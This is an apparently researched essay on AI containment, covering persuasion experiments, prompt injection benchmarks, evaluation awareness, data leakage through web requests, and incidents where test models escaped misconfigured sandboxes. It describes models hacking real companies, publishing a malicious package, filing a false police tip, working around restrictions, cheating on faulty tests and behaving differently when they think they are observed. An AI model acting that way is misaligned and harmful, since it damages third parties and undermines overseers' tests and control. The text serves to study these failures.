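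probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Suppose we sort all the predictors that training could randomly start with into groups with similar training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. This is because no group's dangerous share can exceed C × R after training, so the average across groups can't either.

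The safety argument therefore depends on C and R being small, which the theorem doesn't show. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm usually requires many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users before severe harm followed. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

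Bengio and colleagues offer that figure only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure makes the argument look stronger than it is, because a neural network's mistakes are seldom independent. A predictor that had wrongly learned that flattery is harmless could misjudge all 10,000 replies for the same reason. They exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, but such mistakes would be just as bad for users.

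The argument for a small C is that nothing in consequence-invariant training points towards the dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. This is plausible, but nobody can calculate C or R directly. Finding many dangerous predictors with similar training error could refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not confirm it.

The bound also does not cover people who misuse an honest predictor, agents that developers build around one, or interactions among several predictors. It assumes that nobody has skewed the data on purpose and that the designers have named the right harm. It does not show whether the predictor reports everything it has learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out that training based only on behaviour cannot directly reward a system for saying what it believes. Bengio and colleagues try to solve this problem by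 making the system state its reasons as sentences, each with its own probability, but they concede that it might have beliefs it never puts into words. Their paper also specifies what the labelling of sources must achieve without giving a finished procedure for it.

### How easily text persuades people

An oracle with goals could use its answers to influence the people who read them. Even if it has none, its operator may have goals and could do the same. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, began testing the claim that a person determined to keep an AI contained could simply refuse to let it out. He played the AI in typed conversations with a volunteer, who played the gatekeeper. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* summarises the usual rules. The gatekeeper must keep talking for two hours and wins by not releasing the AI. The AI player may not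 offer real bribes or make real threats, and a release counts only if the gatekeeper grants it knowingly and voluntarily.

According to *AI-Box Experiment*, an account on a personal website, Yudkowsky won the first two games. People then offered him up to $5,000 if he could persuade them too, and he won one of three further games.

Three wins in five games show that the gatekeeper's task is harder than it sounds, but little else. Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, the players were volunteers with an interest in the subject, and a release had no consequences. *Here's my theory on this particular AI-Box experiment* suggests that Yudkowsky won by pointing out that news of an AI victory would make people take the danger seriously. That argument might move a player but would be no use to a real AI. The games may also make release look easier than it would be. A commenter on *i played as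 ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* observes that a real gatekeeper could think about a request overnight and consult other people, which the rules forbid. And since a human played the AI, the games can't show what a more persuasive machine would achieve.

Controlled trials have since measured how well AI systems persuade people about politics and charity, though not about releasing an AI from a box. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain and 707 political issues in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation. The most persuasive ordinary model, a version of GPT-4o, shifted opinion by about 12 points compared with a control group. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

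GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. This is a reason to prefer oracles that give one answer and stop, because a model in conversation can adapt to each objection. Tailoring arguments to personal information added less than one point. Instructing models to supply facts and evidence increased persuasion much more, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

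*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who persuade competitively or professionally, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. Elite debaters, including four world champions, had cash incentives and time to prepare. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more. The AI systems averaged 294 words a message with almost no delay, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

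When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had by then received extra coaching. This is the best experimental support so far for limiting an oracle's bandwidth, although the restricted AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters, who shifted opinion by 9.7 points. Readers' own judgment offered little protection, since inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they read was false. After five to ten months, however, an average shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9.

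Containment depends more on what a gatekeeper does than on what the gatekeeper thinks, and opinions are a poor guide to actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials in which a total of 14,779 people were asked to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one trial and 19.7 in the other. The approaches that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on actions was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. If that holds for containment, the main worry is a gatekeeper who is already half inclined to grant more access. But signing a petition is quick and free, so these figures can't be applied to a decision with serious consequences.

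People may also become warier with experience. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that models were more persuasive than people who were paid to persuade, but that participants complied less over repeated interactions once the AI had proved unreliable. This wariness protects a laboratory only if its staff find out which answers were wrong.

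All these trials paid people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied something closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot and let 3,160 people use it for four weeks. Then, for some users, they secretly instructed it to argue against the user's views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 shift from a single openly persuasive conversation.

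The effect was small partly because four in ten people in the covert group never saw the subject mentioned. But even among those who did see the arguments, views shifted by only about 0.07 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained case. The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. However, the instruction was deliberately restrained, and the researchers didn't train the models to persuade. An oracle would also have better opportunities to persuade than this chatbot did, because a laboratory that asks for advice has raised the subject itself and intends to act on the reply.

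## What changes when a system can read the outside world

The laboratory now lets its assistant read the web and the files on a shared drive, and see through a camera pointed at the freezer, but still doesn't let it change anything. The assistant's answers should improve. Although this looks like the safest way to widen access, it makes the assistant's behaviour harder to predict and tests of it less informative, because the laboratory no longer decides what the assistant takes in.

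### Inputs that nobody at the laboratory chose

When the staff typed every question themselves, they could test the assistant on questions much like the ones it would later get. They can't do this for the web, where strangers add and change pages every minute. As a result, the system gets inputs unlike those it was trained or tested on, a problem called distribution shift. The learner in the kart game caused this problem by drifting to the edge of the track, but a system that reads the web can encounter it without making a mistake.

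Suppose the assistant reads the freezer's display through the camera. It misreads 1% of clear images and 20% of images in which frost covers part of the display. If the laboratory tests it in winter, when 5% of the images are frosty, the error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 2%. In a humid summer, when half the images are frosty, the error rate is 10.5%. That is about five times the winter rate, even though the assistant's accuracy on each kind of image hasn't changed.

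A careful laboratory could have predicted this by measuring the two error rates separately and estimating how often frost would form. It could not have made such a prediction for a kind of image missing from its tests. For example, if the manufacturer updated the display to show Fahrenheit, the laboratory could not use the winter results to estimate how often the assistant would get the temperature wrong.

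### Instructions hidden in what a system reads

In a *prompt injection*, someone places an instruction in material that an AI system will process, hoping that the system will follow it. A page about freezer maintenance might include an instruction for any AI that reads it to recommend a certain brand. The scaffolding adds the page to the same context as the researcher's question, so the model has to distinguish its user's request from text it was only meant to read. The page's author doesn't need to know that the laboratory exists, because the page can reach any assistant that looks up the subject.

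Current models differ widely in how often such attacks succeed against them. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports results on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built from 1,804 attacks that had worked well against several models. Against Fable 5.1, attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. In nearly a quarter of Fable 5.1's runs, a safety filter had passed the request to an older Claude model, but this made almost no difference to the success rate.

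Even a low success rate adds up over repeated attempts. On Fable 5.1, 5 of 7,124 single attempts succeeded, or 0.07%. If attempts were independent, at least one of fifteen would succeed about 1.05% of the time. Gray Swan measured almost exactly that rate, so there is no sign that later attempts were less dangerous than the first. An attacker who publishes a web page gets an attempt every time an assistant reads it.

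The rates also depend heavily on which attacks are in the test. In July, according to The Decoder, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time within fifteen attempts on Gray Swan's test. In September the figure was 4.8%, after the test gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The Decoder also reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 web-browsing scenarios. This is impressive, but a system that failed 2% of the time would still pass all 129 about once in fourteen tries. OpenAI has said that the problem may never be fully solved.

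VentureBeat reported in February that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a computer through its screen without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, 78.6% of attacks had succeeded. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked. The model was the same, so what it was reading and doing mattered more than its general ability to resist.

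Most of Gray Swan's attacks aim at irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or sending money, and an assistant that can only read has few ways to cause such harm. But an instruction hidden in a web page can still change its answer. If the instruction leads the assistant to recommend a worse freezer, the laboratory may well buy it.

### Telling a test from real use

An assistant on a sealed computer can judge whether it is being tested only from the wording of a question. Once it can read the web, it can also check whether a company named in the question exists, or find the question itself in a published test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes such cases in BrowseComp, which tests how well a model can find obscure facts online. Answers to BrowseComp questions have leaked onto public web pages. In some runs, Opus 4.6 worked out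 which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can recognise tests from the text alone. It showed 12 models 413 records of tests and 333 records of real use, and asked whether each one came from a test. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model did best in each of the three families of closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

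These scores probably overstate how often models notice a test without prompting, because the researchers asked them outright. But the scores could be too low if a model hid what it had recognised. Distribution shift also affects them, because the records of real use came from public sources, which are unlikely to match the conversations that any one company's model has with its users. Which AI had produced a record should have made no difference to how test-like the models found real use, but it accounted for about 11% of the variation.

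A model's ability to recognise a test distorts the results only if the model then behaves differently. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that checked for this with a task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an extra line said that the task was part of a benchmark. The line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Testing Fable 5.2 only with the extra line would have underestimated its cheating by a factor of about five. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, so it is weak evidence about how the model behaves elsewhere. The runs without the line were also a test, and the model may sometimes have recognised this.

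Anthropic's own checks suggest the same thing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released alongside Fable 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model's internal signals linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema rightly objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much.

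A model that thinks it is being tested might behave well because it expects someone to check, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation matters. It may also be wrong about where it is. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation, while a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

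A realistic test is harder to build once the assistant can read the outside world. A laboratory testing a sealed computer only has to write a believable question, but one testing an assistant that can read also needs believable web pages, files and camera images that agree with one another.

### A request for a page is also a message

To read a web page, the assistant has to request it from a server, and the server's owner learns when the request was made and which address it was for. If the assistant searches for reasons a particular cell culture might die in storage, the search company learns something about the laboratory's work, even though nobody meant to reveal it.

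The address a system requests can also carry information unrelated to the page. A character chosen from 64 symbols carries 6 bits, so an address with 100 freely chosen characters carries 600 bits. By comparison, Armstrong and O'Rourke worried about how to combine oracle answers of 5 bits each. Anthropic lists visiting a web address, filling in forms and clicking buttons among the actions that attackers can exploit in a browsing agent. An assistant that can read private files and request pages can leak the files by putting their contents in the addresses, even if it has no permission to write anything.

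The laboratory can shrink this channel. If it allows requests for only 1,024 approved pages, each request carries at most 10 bits, not counting its timing. If it downloads copies of the pages in advance and lets the assistant read only those, the assistant sends nothing outside, although the copies go out of date. The camera doesn't create an outward channel, since its images travel only inwards.

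The assistant also determines what it reads next by choosing which pages to request. A bad search can therefore lead to a misleading page, which can lead to a worse search, even though nothing in the outside world has changed.

### Stored knowledge and fresh information

Keeping a system ignorant also has dangers. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 with knowledge that ended in June. If the freezer's manufacturer had announced a recall in August, a sealed assistant running on that model would have kept recommending the freezer, even if it had good intentions. In Shah and colleagues' imagined power-grid example, access to the maintenance records would have stopped the agent from causing the power cut just as well as a cap on the load, and the agent could still have used the line fully after the repair.

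Fresh information helps only if the assistant trusts it about as much as its accuracy warrants. Suppose the assistant's memory is right on about 80% of certain yes-or-no questions, web pages are right on about 95%, and errors in memory are unrelated to errors on the pages. When a page contradicts the assistant's memory, exactly one of them is right. The page is right and the memory wrong in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of all cases, and the reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%. So the assistant should believe the page, which will be right in 19 out of every 23 disagreements.

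If people with something to sell have written so many of the pages that only half are right, the same calculation gives a 10% chance that the page is right and the assistant's memory is wrong, against a 40% chance of the reverse. The assistant should then keep to what it remembers, because believing the page would make its answers worse. It has to judge whether the pages are reliable enough to believe, largely from the pages themselves. The laboratory can help by choosing sources, such as the manufacturer's own site, though this gives up some of the breadth that made the web useful.

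The case for withholding sensors is also weaker for a language model than for a machine that starts with no knowledge. Such a machine learns only through its sensors, so whoever controls them controls what it knows. By the time a language model is put on the sealed computer, it has been pretrained on a large part of what people have written. It may already know the chemistry, the freezer's manual, the usual ways of persuading people and a good deal about how researchers test AI systems. It also has language before any experience of the physical world, whereas *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) points out that biological intelligence started with sensing and moving and reached language late.

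Disconnecting such a model from the web keeps it from seeing recent events, private files and local facts such as this morning's freezer temperature. This can be well worth doing, because an assistant that has never seen the laboratory's passwords can't reveal them, and one that can't look up its test questions has to answer from what it knows or guess. But a developer who wants a model not to know a subject, such as how to make a dangerous pathogen, has to keep it out of the training data, long before anyone decides what to connect the model to.

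### Whether doubt early in a search predicts failure

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that having an assistant state its confidence at every step, and intervening when the number drops, is a poor way to catch a failing search early. The researchers gave five openly released models a search engine and a tool for reading pages, with up to 80 tool uses per question. The questions came from BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart and a set of expert-level academic questions. At each step the model rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers also calculated how uncertain it was about each token it wrote.

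At the end of a search, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal exceeded 0.60, which is not far above guessing. Even nine tenths of the way through, all were below 0.70, and combining several didn't help.

This seems to happen because agents keep changing direction. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over the first four searches as it tried different combinations of clues. The next page it opened was about the right man, and its confidence rose to 85%. Its early doubts were about approaches it then abandoned. In BrowseComp, 87% of runs contained at least one such change, and the average run had 8.5.

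A rule that flagged every search in which the agent's confidence was below 90% at the halfway point would have caught 96% of the failures, but it would also have flagged nearly every search. Of the flagged searches, 64% failed, compared with 62% of all searches. Applied at the end of the search, the same rule caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the searches it flagged had failed. The researchers therefore recommend letting the agent finish and starting again if its final confidence is low. In their experiments, this gave more correct answers for the same number of steps than interrupting the agent to make it reconsider.

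This advice suits a system that can only read, because the laboratory can discard a bad answer before anyone acts on it. The researchers also tested three of the models on command-line tasks, where an agent can create, change or delete files. On these tasks, confidence halfway through was more informative, with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78, and agents changed direction much less often. An agent that abandons a poor search loses only time, but if it deletes a file, it can't use that file in any later step.

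## What changes when a system can act on computers and the internet

The laboratory now gives its assistant an account on the freezer's control software. The model still produces only text, but some of that text now goes to software that executes it as commands, instead of to a person who could decide not to act on it.

### How text becomes an action

The laboratory's developers list the tools in the model's context, with a name and short description for each. To lower the temperature, the model writes a command that names the right tool and gives the value −80. The scaffolding passes the command to the freezer's controller and returns the reply, such as a confirmation or an error message. The model might then read the thermometer, find that the temperature hasn't changed and try another command. This loop continues until the model writes an answer without a command or runs out of steps or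 time.

An agent can do a lot with few tools. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave programming agents only five tools, for listing files, reading a file, writing a file, running some tests and submitting their work. Each agent could use these tools at most 20 times in total, but it still had a great deal of freedom because it could write any program into a file.

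The model's commands have no effect until the scaffolding carries them out, so the scaffolding is a natural place to check them. According to Claude Code Docs' *Tools reference*, users of Anthropic's programming agent can write rules that control which tools the model may use and when it must ask first. Such rules are easy to write for a tool that only changes a freezer's temperature, but much harder for a general command line, because the same tool can list a folder, delete it or send it to a stranger.

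### Mistakes that nobody can undo

If the assistant sets the freezer to 8 degrees instead of −80, it can correct the setting as soon as it reads the thermometer. By the next morning the samples will have thawed, and correcting the setting won't save them. The same action can be reversible or irreversible depending on how soon somebody notices. A deleted file can be recovered if there was a backup, while a sent email is irreversible almost at once. Ross and colleagues' reassuring limit on errors relied on an expert who could easily repair a wrong choice, so it doesn't cover the thawed samples, which no expert can restore.

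Suppose the assistant takes 1,000 actions a day, 20 of them irreversible, and gets one in a thousand wrong. It will make about one error a day, but an irreversible one only about every 50 days. If a person checks the irreversible actions and catches nine errors in ten, an irreversible error will get through about every 500 days. But someone has to know beforehand which actions are irreversible, and they probably wouldn't include the freezer setting.

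### Notes, passwords and speed

An assistant that can write files and schedule commands can have effects that last after it finishes a job or is shut down. Suppose it reads a web page that wrongly describes a freezer alarm as harmless, and it copies the claim into its notes. The page may later disappear, but the assistant will still read the note before every job, and the note may not record where the claim came from. The assistant could also schedule a command that resets the freezer every night. That command will keep running even after the laboratory shuts the assistant down.

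Passwords and other credentials let access grow without anyone deciding to widen it. The freezer's controller might store a password for the ordering system, which might store one for the accounts department. If each machine the assistant enters leads on average to m new ones, and m is below 1, the expected total is 1 + m + m² + …, or 1/(1 − m). If m is 1 or more, only the size of the network limits the spread. Real networks are less uniform, but the formula shows why removing stray passwords can help so much. Halving m from 0.9 to 0.45 cuts the expected total from 10 machines to fewer than 2.

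An agent can also act faster than a person can review its actions. An agent that acts every 30 seconds takes 2,880 actions in a day. A person who spends a minute reviewing each action can review 480 in an eight-hour day, so a single agent would need six full-time reviewers. Developers mostly have other AI systems do the reviewing or do it after the fact.

### Four tests with an open connection

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records for tests that should have been isolated but weren't. Its review of 141,006 test runs turned up three incidents within two days (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

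That search relied on an AI agent, and it missed some transcripts. Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed over 150,000 hours, so an AI reviewer was the only realistic choice. But because the earlier search missed some transcripts, this result should not be treated as a guarantee.

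All four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests that the same outside company had built. Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The instructions also set no limits on where it could look. The models ran without the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and nobody stepped in.

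Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions attacking the fictional company without success. It then came across a real company with nearly the same name, broke into its web application, downloaded user records and deleted a user's account. This happened in four runs. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real. When researchers later paused the transcript at various points and questioned the model, it said 89% of the time that the company was real, and 75% of the time that the model was authorised to be there. It usually argued that the organisers must have arranged the access, since the exercise's network could reach the site. When the researchers asked who exactly had given permission, the model conceded every time that its actions weren't permitted.

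During a test exercise, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up. The command for giving up failed because of a fault in the test software, and the model tried it seven more times over the run. Meanwhile, it found a machine that belonged to somebody else, used a password stored there to gain full control, and collected more credentials. It almost always described the machines it attacked as part of the exercise, and only 1% of its reasoning passages raised the possibility that they were unrelated.

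An internal research model also lost its target, because the test environment shut the target down after 24 hours. It spent about 50,000 tokens trying to work out whether the internet it could now reach was real. The security certificates were genuine, but some replies seemed too fast to have come from far away. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the whole internet and broke into neighbouring systems, which it took for other contestants' targets. Eventually it recognised a real company's name and stopped.

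Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software comes, so that the fictional company would install it. Getting an account there took hundreds of actions, including searches for a phone number and for money to pay for one. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes these systems all belonged to security companies that routinely inspect new software. One of the companies leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the company's live database.

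Early on, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the registry was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the organisations behind the security certificates and the computers' clocks showed 2026. When the scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

### Two readings of the same incidents

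In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment. A harness is the software around a model. This was a reasonable first interpretation, because people had told the models something false, and a good exercise is supposed to look real. The newest of the three models known by then to be involved had also stopped on its own, which suggested that better models would behave better.

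In September, Anthropic largely withdrew that explanation. The explanation had relied on what the models said they believed, and further experiments gave reasons to doubt it. In its new assessment, Anthropic named two faults: *biased reasoning*, which is reading the evidence selectively to justify what the model is doing, and *recklessness*, which is continuing a task even when this could do harm.

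In one experiment, fresh copies of Mythos 5 that knew nothing about the exercise saw the results of its commands one at a time, and judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, only 1% of Mythos 5's actions were followed by a clear statement from it that the system was real. For the internal research model, the figures were 66% and 31% in the stretch where it was weighing whether the system was real.

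Bias explains only part of this gap, because the fresh copies hadn't read an instruction ruling out internet access. Suppose that instruction justified a 99% belief in the simulation. One observation ten times as likely in the real world as in a simulation would lower the belief only to about 91%, but three independent ones would lower it to about 9%. The defence that a very good simulation would look just as real gets weaker as the simulation has to include more of the world, and Mythos 5's belief ended up requiring one with phone services and cryptocurrency.

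In a second experiment, the researchers restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to publishing the package and edited the preceding output to make the internet look more clearly real. The share of replays in which the model noted that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. This result is harder to dismiss than the first. If Mythos 5 had gone ahead only because it thought nothing real was at stake, making it doubt this should have made it act outside the test environment less often.

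When the researchers added a line stating that the machine was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. It seemed to hold back only when it was certain that its target was real. At one point Mythos 5 put the chance of that at 5%, which is a high risk to take with other people's computers. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered the estimate to 1% or 2% and did not stop.

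Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. It already accepted that its target was real, so it acted against the company in about two thirds of replays with or without proof that the company had existed for years. A notice on the company's system that outsiders weren't permitted cut this to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was only reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

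Instructions also lost their effect quickly. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read. It stopped in 55% if it had worked for one more turn after the reminder, and in 40% after three turns. A run of almost 1,900 actions is long enough for an instruction to lose much of its effect, whereas a block on outside connections stays equally effective throughout.

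The research model's decision to stop had looked encouraging in July, but it was unusual. In replays from the same moment, each lasting up to ten more actions, the model backed off only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time and within 500 about 94% of the time. But if the decisions are closely correlated, a model that doesn't stop at first may never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

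When the same model had a working command for ending an impossible task and a promise of no penalty, it quit every time within four turns of losing its target. So taking away a model's means of acting isn't always safer. The early Opus 4.6 might have done no damage if its command for giving up had worked.

Each reading seems right but incomplete. The misconfiguration let the models out, and faults in their reasoning led them to do so much afterwards. Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. It found no hidden goals, coordination between models or attempts to conceal anything.

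A separate incident supports the second part, because testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately switched on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond what the testers intended in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge into accepting it. The institute found that no real-world harm resulted.

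Monitoring doesn't fully solve the problem either. When Anthropic tested several monitors on the incidents, its live monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated.

### How newer models behave in the same situation

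Anthropic also built simulated versions of these tests that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

The improvement is more uneven than it appears from those two numbers. The researchers also replayed single turns from the original incidents using different models, and the table gives the approximate share of replays in which each model held back on the next turn.

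| Point in the original incident | Original model | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 commits to publishing the package | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| The research model turns to neighbouring systems | near 0% | near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 finds the real company | 17% | just under 50% | 82% |

Opus 5 was perfect in one case and almost useless in another, so a laboratory that tested it on only one of them would have been badly misled. The replays also have a weakness, because each model continued someone else's work for only one turn.

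The 30% is also hard to interpret. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might hold back in the real world. But Mythos 5 also said that the real internet was simulated, so such statements are a weak safeguard. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated replicas of the British incident, Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. The paper recommends that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

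### Unintended actions on ordinary websites

The models in those tests had been told to hack something, which few users ask for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes how Claude models behaved on real websites, some run by American government agencies. The models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of their own page-reading tool. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the earlier ones and their real-world effects minimal.

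In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model filled it in, claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description of a perpetrator. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but didn't cover forms in general.

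It is difficult to write a list of forbidden actions that covers everything a web page might offer, and a list of permitted actions would be shorter. An action that takes seconds can also go unnoticed for months. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model sent the tip through a website on 18 July, and that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

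Most cases in the October report are examples of what Anthropic calls "persistence", where a model that can't complete its task works around a restriction instead of stopping. This is a problem for containment because restrictions are supposed to make some tasks impossible, and impossible tasks trigger this behavior. Anthropic has since cut off live web access in its internal tests.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

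An agent with shared files or a chat channel also reads what other agents write. Vaid tested whether agents pick up cheating this way, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The cheating was a form of *reward hacking*, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. Each agent had to write a program for a problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so that every correct program failed it. The rules forbade tailoring the program to the tests. An agent could honestly submit a correct program that failed, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing a program that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer that test required.

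Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said the system would mark a program as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

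When the record showed that a teammate had cheated and the work had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A single example raised the rate of cheating from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for a version of GPT-5.6. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 cheat out of 172. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. In another experiment, telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater lowered copying from 96% to 68%.

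Vaid offers two explanations, and both probably play a part. An accepted cheat may work as permission, or it may simply supply a method, since nothing else in the record passed the test. The sentence about acceptance supports the first explanation, because it led agents to cheat without showing them how. Agents also copied rejected cheats, which supports the second. However, a method alone had a fairly small effect. Lone agents cheated in 12 of 60 cases when they saw a working cheat as an anonymous piece of code, and in 4 of 60 when they did not.

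In larger groups, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one agent that always cheated in each. Every agent could see the latest work of six others, and none of the work was labelled "accepted". Vaid also planted honest agents, and where these stayed silent, the cheating rate rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Cheating could also start without an example to copy. When agents saw six honest teammates fail, 14% cheated, but none did when the record was empty.

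Warnings reduced cheating if they came early. When honest agents in the networks posted messages about the faulty test, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the teammate's cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it. A warning in the team chat reduced cheating, but an honest agent's note above its own code in the record made no clear difference.

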